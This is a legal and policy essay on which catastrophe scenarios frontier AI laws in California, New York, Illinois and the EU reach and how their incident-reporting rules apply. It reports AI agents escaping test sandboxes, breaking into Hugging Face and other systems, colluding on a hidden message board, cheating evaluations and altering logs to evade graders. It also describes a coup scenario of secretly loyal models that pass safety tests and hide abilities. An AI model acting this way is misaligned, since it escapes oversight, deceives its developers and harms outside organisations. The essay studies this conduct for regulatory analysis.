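# AI catastrophe scenarios that frontier AI laws do not reach

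## The frontier AI laws and the elements of their definitions

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and the European Union regulates the same companies in one part of its much broader AI Act. Each law defines the disasters it covers, and that definition determines most of what a developer has to assess, write about and report. For example, a company may have to publish its plan for keeping terrorists from making a nerve agent with its model, without having to publish anything about the model's use in a coup.

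The definitions fit some imagined catastrophes closely, especially an AI-assisted biological attack, but fit others badly. The leaders of an AI company, or a government, could use the company's model to take political power. People could gradually lose control of institutions that hand more and more decisions to AI. Systems from different developers could together do damage that none would do alone. One fault could repeat wherever a popular model runs, and harms too small to notice individually could add up to a very large one. Whether the laws reach any of these scenarios depends on particular phrases. Few if any courts have interpreted those phrases, so many of them have competing readings and no settled meaning.

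### What the laws require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and an analysis for a California State Assembly committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than that bill.

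Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one that closely follows California's law. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

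All three states use the same thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts how a model behaves). A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

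AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in an archive of AI laws, places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, then comply with it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the developer uses, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of internal use (the developer's own use of its models). With each new model, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report on intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report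 critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

These duties mostly require developers to write things down and disclose them, and the acts rarely forbid the scenarios they reach. None of the three sets a level of safety that a model must meet or gives an official the power to stop a release on safety grounds. New York and Illinois bar a large developer from operating without a disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A developer largely chooses what goes into its framework, but breaking the framework is a violation. Illinois goes furthest by requiring a yearly independent audit, which has no analog in California or New York law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*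 (2026). The auditor checks compliance with the framework and transparency duties, so the audit uses the same definition of risk.

All three penalty sections also name only large frontier developers. So on the plain wording, a smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

In the European Union, the duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August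 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The strictest EU duties apply to models "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes a model is in that class once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers can meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, the relevant part of which is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Unlike the state laws, the Chapter bars a signatory from proceeding with developing, selling or using a model unless it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Without that determination, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The signatory sets its own criteria for "acceptable" but has to justify them to the AI Office.

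| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Presumption above 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
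| Independent compliance audit | No | No | Yearly | No, but outside evaluators test models in many cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

### The seven elements of catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in one sentence, with an attached list of conduct and three exclusions. The sentence has seven elements, and a scenario that lacks any one of them falls outside the definition, however severe the harm.

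The risk must come from a covered developer, meaning a frontier developer of any size. A company that only uses or builds on somebody else's model is a deployer, and its carelessness does not count. A company that lightly adapts a purchased model is still a deployer, since it has not itself used 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois define "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body, so a public agency that trained its own frontier model would not be a frontier developer there. California's chapter has no such definition.

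There must then be a "foreseeable and material risk" from that developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Storage covers weights that could be stolen from a server, and use covers internal use, so a model need not be on sale to create a catastrophic risk. "Foreseeable" and "material" are harder to apply, because the statute does not identify who must be able to foresee the risk and sets no probability threshold for "material". In practice, the developer makes the first judgment when it writes its framework. A developer that honestly regards a scenario as fanciful has a defence even if it is wrong, because the ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

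The causal element requires the developer's activity to "materially contribute" to the harm. This allows for other causes, including a human criminal who carries out most of the crime. The parties would probably dispute how much the model added to what the criminal could already do. New York's act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible.

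The harm must also reach one of two sizes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. They can't be combined with property damage, so 40 deaths with $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold. Property may be "tangible or intangible", which plausibly includes destroyed data and stolen money. However, a separate section excludes a fall in the value of equity from property damage, so a $50 billion drop in a company's stock market value after an AI failure would not count. The definition has no measure for a stolen election or mass unemployment.

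The harm must also arise from "a single incident", a phrase that none of the three acts defines. One release of a pathogen is plainly a single incident, but if a model carries out ten thousand thefts over six months under one plan, a court could count one incident or ten thousand.

The definition is also grammatically ambiguous. The single-incident phrase comes directly after the phrase about a billion dollars in property damage, with no comma between them, so a lawyer could argue that it limits only the property measure. More than 50 deaths would then count however they came about, provided that the developer's activity materially contributed. SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally, which gives this argument some support. But on the same argument, the list of conduct that follows would not apply to deaths either, even though it begins with weapons of mass destruction, whose obvious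 effect is death. The Legislature's findings also match the list closely, giving hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risk. The better reading applies both the single-incident requirement and the conduct list to both measures.

The conduct list names what the model must be doing in the incident, and any one of three things is enough:

- helping someone, at the level of an expert, to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
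- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its frontier developer or user.

The items differ in how they treat human involvement. Help with a weapon counts even when a person directs the model at every step, but a cyberattack counts only when nobody meaningfully oversees it. An attack in which criminals approve each of the model's moves would therefore not count, unless a court held that an attacker's supervision is not "meaningful". The item on evading control requires no crime or weapon, but it does require disobedience, so it does not cover a model that does exactly what its developer and its user want.

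The statute covers few crimes, and omits treason, bribery, election fraud and manslaughter. The omission of manslaughter matters because people who kill by accident do not ordinarily commit murder. Murder requires a guilty state of mind, and the statute provides no method for attributing one to a model. The test is whether the conduct would constitute one of the listed crimes "if the conduct had been committed by a human", so a court would have to decide what that imaginary human intended.

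Finally, the risk must not fall under any of three exclusions. The first covers risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained general-purpose model of any size). The second covers "lawful activity of the federal government", but not unlawful federal activity or the activity of state and foreign governments. The third covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which mostly repeats the causal element. Outside the definition, a closing section provides that SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer, or where federal law preempts (displaces) it.

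By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. These recommendations can lead to changes in which models and companies the law covers. The required review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines which disasters the law covers.

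### Critical safety incidents, and the wording in New York and Illinois

Catastrophic risk mainly governs what developers plan for. A separate term, critical safety incident, governs what they must report after something has happened. It has four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration (removal) of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
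3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Theft of weights and loss of control are reportable only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. One injured person is enough, so on this point the reporting duty is wider than the definition of catastrophic risk. But the theft of even the most capable model's weights would not be reportable as theft if nobody was physically harmed. A materialised catastrophic risk is reportable without a separate injury requirement, and property damage alone can be enough, though the incident must meet all seven elements of the catastrophic risk definition. Deception is reportable without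 any harm, but only if the model deceives its developer, which leaves out deception of users or outside companies.

California's whistleblower protections, which are in a different code, use slightly wider terms. There, the same definitions refer to foundation models, with no computing threshold, and include theft of weights that results in damage to property. The wider terms affect which employees are protected and what they may disclose, but do not expand what the company must report.

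New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in almost the same words as California. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and New York's S. 8828 both use California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, its single-incident requirement, its list of conduct and its exclusions. Both also leave out losses in equity value. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison of New York with California, also finds that the two states share a definition of catastrophic risk. A scenario that falls outside California's definition will therefore almost always fall outside the other two.

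The differences lie around the definition:

- New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, and its act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.
- New York has no whistleblower provisions of its own. Illinois has provisions much like California's.
- California's 15 days for an incident report run from discovery of the incident. The 72 hours in New York and Illinois can start earlier, once the developer has learned enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In all three states, an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury goes to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

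New York also gives its new oversight office, inside the Department of Financial Services, the power to make rules. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It is unsettled whether these could cover risks outside the statutory definition. A developer would probably object that nothing in the act expressly lets the office rewrite that definition, and the office could answer that the act refers to "safety and transparency" generally.

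### The EU's definition and the Code's lists

European law uses a looser definition. Article 3(65) of the AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or can reasonably be expected to harm, public health, safety or security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and sell the results. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions* gives the definition of "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

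This definition does not require a death toll, a dollar figure, a single incident or conduct from a set list, and damage to fundamental rights can qualify on its own. The demanding requirement is that the risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 111* explains that these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a harm that any ordinary model could cause just as easily is hard to bring within the definition. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter urged the Commission to read the duties as covering only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They wrote the Chapter on the assumption that between 5 and 15 providers would be subject to it.

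The Chapter turns the definition into lists. It names four specified systemic risks:

- the enabling of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning the enabling of large-scale sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

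Three of these overlap with the American conduct list but are wider. Cyber offence, for instance, covers attacks that people carry out with a model's help. Manipulation has no American counterpart.

Appendix 1 of the Chapter is much broader. Its examples of possible systemic risks include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure, public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and the environment. They also include "risks from concentration of power", a phrase with no equivalent in any of the three state laws. A second list covers risk sources, factors that might give rise to a risk alone or together. These include a tendency to collude with other AI models, mis-coordination or conflict with them, interactions with other AI systems, the level of human oversight and the number of business users and end-users. Power seizure, interacting systems and repeated faults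 therefore all appear in the appendix, at least as examples of risks or as risk sources.

Appearing there has modest consequences. Under Measure 2.1 of the Chapter, a risk can reach the assessment stage in two ways. A signatory must identify the four specified systemic risks for every model with systemic risk, regardless of how likely it thinks they are. For all other risks, the signatory lists those that could stem from the model, drawing on the examples in Appendix 1, and analyses their characteristics and sources. It then decides which of them are systemic risks stemming from its model. Three characteristics are essential: the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Six others count in favour, including speed, irreversibility and the power of a few actors to cause disproportionate harm. If a signatory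 considers concentration of power and concludes in good faith that it lacks one of the essential characteristics, the signatory need not assess it further.

If the signatory does identify a wider risk, most of the Chapter applies to it in full. The signatory must develop scenarios for the risk, run model evaluations, estimate its probability and severity, and determine whether it is acceptable. For a specified systemic risk, the signatory must also define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached, but it may use different criteria for any other risk where tiers are unsuitable.

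The AI Office can see part of how a signatory selects risks. Before a model goes on the market, the signatory gives the Office a report describing how it identified risks of the wider types, which shows whether it took concentration of power seriously. The Office can also lead signatories to give a topic more attention, because they must take into account relevant information it sends them. How strongly the Office urges signatories to consider risks outside the specified four will matter more than the wording of the appendix.

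The AI Act may not cover unreleased models at all, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that such models may still fall under the Act and that companies cannot assume they are exempt. The state laws are clearer because they explicitly mention internal use.

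### A scenario that passes every test

The following hypothetical case satisfies all seven elements. A company lets an AI agent, a program in which a frontier model takes actions by itself, work unsupervised through a weekend. To finish its task, the agent breaks into a freight-booking program that hundreds of firms use. It plants code there that destroys the firms' data and damages warehouse machinery, causing $2 billion in damage.

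| Element | The facts that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Covered developer | The developer trained the model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Foreseeable and material risk from development, storage, use or deployment | The developer's tests before release showed that the model could break into software of this kind |
| Material contribution | The model found the flaw, wrote the code and ran it |
| Size of harm | $2 billion in lost data and damaged machinery |
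| Single incident | One piece of code, spreading through one program over one weekend |
| Conduct list | A cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight |
| No exclusion | The method was not public, no federal agency was involved and the model itself did the damage |

Small changes to the scenario could reverse this result. If an employee had watched the agent and approved each step, the attack would have had human oversight and would no longer match the conduct list. If $1.2 billion of the loss came from a fall in the victims' share prices, only $800 million would count. If the agent had damaged each firm separately over a year, through a different flaw each time, the developer could argue that there was no single incident.

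On the original facts, the attack is a critical safety incident because a catastrophic risk has materialised. The developer has 15 days to report it in California and, once their laws take effect, 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Under the EU Code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Before the attack, a large frontier developer would have had to describe how it assesses and mitigates this kind of risk. If it did so, followed its framework and reported on time, it owes no penalty under any of the three state laws, whatever the damage. If it concealed the attack, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.05% of the harm. The EU rules are stricter before release, because cyber offence is a specified systemic risk and a signatory could not properly have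 released the model without first finding that risk acceptable.

Applied to a scenario, then, these laws can produce three results that are worth keeping apart.

A scenario falls outside a law's definition if it fails at least one element, and the developer then has no duty under that law to assess it. An incident that injures someone may still be reportable, since theft of weights and loss of control have their own reporting tests. The result can differ between jurisdictions because the EU definition has no single-incident requirement and no list of covered conduct.

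Some scenarios fall inside the definition but trigger no strong duty, meaning a duty to prevent the harm or to hold the model back until the risk is acceptable. The law requires only that the developer describe, disclose or consider them. The freight attack is in this category under the state laws, and so is concentration of power under the EU Code if a signatory considers it and sets it aside.

Criminal law, liability for negligence or defective products, competition law or constitutional law may reach a scenario whether or not the frontier AI law does. The duties in all three state acts add to those under other law, so complying with SB 53 does not release a developer from its other legal duties. Firms that lost data in the freight attack could still sue the developer or the company that left the agent running, but they would have to prove their case under ordinary liability rules.

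## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents: a test of the incident reporting rules

The freight attack is hypothetical, but in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The companies reported no deaths or injuries, and the known losses are far below $1 billion. The break-ins therefore show how the reporting rules apply to an event that is alarming mainly because of what it reveals about the models.

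### What the developers disclosed

The best documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and was running the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet.

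According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents escaped onto the internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on several outside services and gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI let two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

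OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Training had made the research model unusually persistent and had sometimes accidentally rewarded cheating.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, and by 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration that left the tests connected to the internet while the models' instructions described a simulation. It also faults the models for discounting evidence that their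 surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

In August, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed its models entered real companies' systems during tests. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google had confirmed the same about its own models, and put the number of companies at three.

More incidents involving OpenAI's agents came to light after the Hugging Face breach. In May, agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Another incident, in June, was a breach of an Australian government health portal. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis by the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), covers both. Agents also took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to each other,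 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### Whether any break-in was a critical safety incident in California

Apart from its size, the Hugging Face breach closely resembles a catastrophic risk under SB 53. It was a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, it arose from a developer's internal use of its models, and an attack on one company over three days is plausibly a single incident. But it fell far below the casualty and damage thresholds, and nobody was reported hurt, which rules out the first three kinds of critical safety incident. It could qualify only as the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

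Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the breach fit this fourth kind. They found every element uncertain. On deception, they noted that the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, and that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

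The August investigations partly answered that question. OpenAI found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs to hide the cheating from the software grading the test. METR and Redwood found faked outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts they studied, though all were easily noticed trials. Both investigations found little sign that the agents meant to deceive people.

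The deception element now depends on whether deceiving a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer. A developer could argue that a grader only scores a test and is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. But companies watch thousands of agents almost entirely through software, and the clause would cover very little if only lies to human employees counted. The agents also used forged credentials to get past OpenAI's access controls, which are controls in the ordinary sense. The attempts to alter the logs failed, but that probably doesn't matter, because the clause covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, and that wording can describe a purpose. On this reading, the element is plausibly met.

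The clause also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better because the exclusion covers only a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill.

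Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish. Arnold and Llerena considered the breach too remote from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage, and pointed out that most improvements in a model's capabilities raise the possible harm to some extent. That position is harder to defend because OpenAI's own report described the breach as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, and as "a critical shift in the security landscape". But the statute does not set a baseline for the increase or define "materially", so a developer that did not report would have a respectable defence.

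The fourth kind also requires a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI notes that public information does not establish whether the research model meets that threshold. OpenAI says only that it is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their evidence on deception, and his statement does not bind a court. But a developer deciding whether to report the next such event will give it a lot of weight.

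The other companies' incidents are easier to classify. Anthropic's incidents lack the deception element if its finding of no concealment is right, and a model that reaches the internet through a connection left open by mistake has not obviously subverted a control. In the Meta and Google incidents, entering another company's systems does not by itself amount to deceiving the developer. None of the disclosed events clearly fits the fourth kind, and there is a serious case only for the Hugging Face breach. The result would probably be the same under the New York and Illinois laws once they take effect.

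The breach may have a larger effect on planning duties. Since July 2026, it has been much harder for a developer to argue that a mass escape of agents from an internal test is not a "foreseeable and material" risk, and a large developer's framework will have to address the possibility of a worse escape.

### The dispute over "serious incident" in the EU

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

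LawAI explains that the drafters wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning products built for particular uses, and never adapted it after adding the chapter on general-purpose models. Of the four outcomes, only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face breach. "Property" here appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report the breach.

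LawAI argues for interpreting the reporting duty in light of its purpose, which is to inform the AI Office about systemic risks that only the companies can see. A definition of "serious incident" that leaves out most cyberattacks would defeat that purpose. The EU's Court of Justice routinely considers a provision's objectives and context as well as its wording. The European Commission's guidelines already extend "serious incident" to serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and the Code of Practice also requires signatories to report such breaches.

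Even that extension is ambiguous, because it could cover only breaches in which somebody attacks the model or the computers it runs on. LawAI argues that a model can be the attacker as well as the target, because the guidelines' examples include "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out. This argument may be unnecessary in the Hugging Face case, since the agents also compromised the OpenAI infrastructure they were running on. It could decide whether the extension covers Anthropic's incidents, where the reported victims were outsiders.

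Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, and a company facing a fine could argue that the Commission cannot add a fifth outcome to the legislature's list of four. The Commission has not settled the point elsewhere. Its draft guidance on serious incidents covers only the separate duty for high-risk AI systems, according to the law firm Freshfields. For now the wider reading is stronger in practice, because only the Commission enforces these duties and OpenAI has signed the Code.

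The second dispute is about models that are not yet on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a contained test into real systems. The European Commission's *Recital 115* says the reporting duty arises when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. That wording supports applying the duty during development, though a recital only helps to interpret the binding articles.

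LawAI argues that the exemption may not prevent the reporting duty from applying here, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, two days before the compromise of Hugging Face began, and agents running on Sol took part. The duty covers incidents that a model indirectly leads to, so Sol's involvement could make the whole breach reportable, including the research model's actions. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt. If the research model had acted alone, the case for reporting would have depended on a much more contested reading of the Act.

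### What the authorities were told, and by whom

OpenAI did inform the AI Office about Hugging Face, whether or not it had to. The public record on the other incidents is patchy.

| Incident | Known contact with authorities | Not publicly established |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face went to the FBI; OpenAI informed the AI Office | When OpenAI informed the AI Office; whether it filed anything with Cal OES |
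| RubyGems, May | OpenAI did not report it to the AI Office | OpenAI's reason |
| Australian health portal, June | None confirmed | Whether OpenAI told the AI Office |
| German wiki, spring | OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report | The date of the report |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | The Commission was in talks with Anthropic by 31 July | Whether Anthropic filed a formal report |

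Hugging Face made a report to the FBI, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, and the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An OpenAI spokesperson also said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, KQED reports. California exempts critical safety incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders could not easily find out about a voluntary filing there.

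Other reporting duties applied regardless of the AI laws. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that UK and EU rules on reporting personal data breaches apply in the same way when the attacker is not human. Under those rules, a data protection authority would learn about exposed personal data, but not necessarily how a model escaped from its developer.

### Whether voluntary disclosure was enough

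A defender of the current rules can point out that the public learned a great deal anyway. OpenAI announced its role the day after it connected its tests to the breach, then published a long technical report and gave outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts. Anthropic searched for incidents without having been accused of any. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could discourage companies from volunteering information and leave governments knowing less.

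But OpenAI could not freely choose to keep the attack secret, because Hugging Face had already announced it and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. The German wiki case is a better test of what happens when no victim goes public. According to PYMNTS, the first news of that case came from Reuters, which drew on a research publication and two sources. OpenAI also set the terms of the outside investigation, which excluded how well its safeguards and its response worked. Arnold and Llerena add that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. Anthropic's review shows that a company can do more than the law requires, but outsiders do not know how many similar reviews other developers have run or what those reviews found.

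### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which safeguards fail but no serious harm follows. OpenAI had several before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again on 8 July.

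Nobody was hurt in any of these events, so SB 53 could have required a report only under the fourth kind of incident. Applying it would have meant judging whether deception had materially increased catastrophic risk, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board at the time. Arnold and Llerena say the basic flaw is that a developer must already understand the danger before it has to send the report that would help others understand it. EU law is little clearer, and LawAI asks the AI Office to say whether near misses count.

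If near misses had been reportable, the deadline would have mattered too. A report of the May event, filed within the 15 days California allows, would have arrived about a month before the attack. For the 5 July event, California's deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow would have ended on 8 July. An earlier report would have given officials a reason to ask questions while the tests were still running, but it might not have prevented anything, since Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to stop a test and the Commission could not enforce the EU duties until August.

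California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend a new definition of reportable incidents that covers loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face breach. A duty to report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls would have applied to most of the warning signs at OpenAI. It would not apply when a developer deliberately directs a model against other people, because no control would have failed.

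## A company leader or insider uses the company's own model to take power

The chief executive of an AI company could use its model against a government without bypassing the company's controls, because a chief executive can often change those controls or authorise exceptions. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar say they think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

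### How AI could replace a plotter's supporters

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or warn others. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways:

- AI workers could be openly loyal to one leader. If a company, ministry or army replaces its staff with systems that put the leader's instructions first, nobody remains to refuse an improper order.
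- AI systems could have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against their apparent instructions. They would seem neutral until that person needed them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, so that nobody else could keep them in check.

Openly obedient AI researchers, secretly loyal models and exclusive access to the best models each make the others easier to obtain. Obedient AI researchers could build a secret loyalty into the next model, and an executive with exclusive access to the best models could hide that loyalty from auditors who have only weaker ones. The secretly loyal model could then perform badly for everyone else, which would leave the executive with the only fully capable version.

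The argument depends on AI that outperforms top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. The two loyalty routes also require governments and armies to have adopted such AI widely. In April 2025 the necessary capabilities were far beyond any existing system, but the gap has since narrowed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has met its goal of an "automated research intern" and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

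Insiders still have exclusive access to a company's newest models for only a short time. The commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated May 2026) cites METR's estimate that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. That leaves little time to prepare a coup. But Forethought worries that once AI speeds up AI research, the same two-month lead could mean an enormous gap in capability.

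### From internal access to control of institutions

This scenario combines several of Forethought's. A company trains a model to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but managers decide these would slow the work. The chief executive then demands a version without safeguards or monitoring, citing productivity. As AI takes over the research, the human researchers leave, and soon hardly anyone can see what the executive asks the model to do.

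The executive tells the AI models that do the company's research to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. They comply, because inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal and their training permits anything legal. Each generation builds the loyalty into its successor. The models behave well in safety tests and hide some of their abilities.

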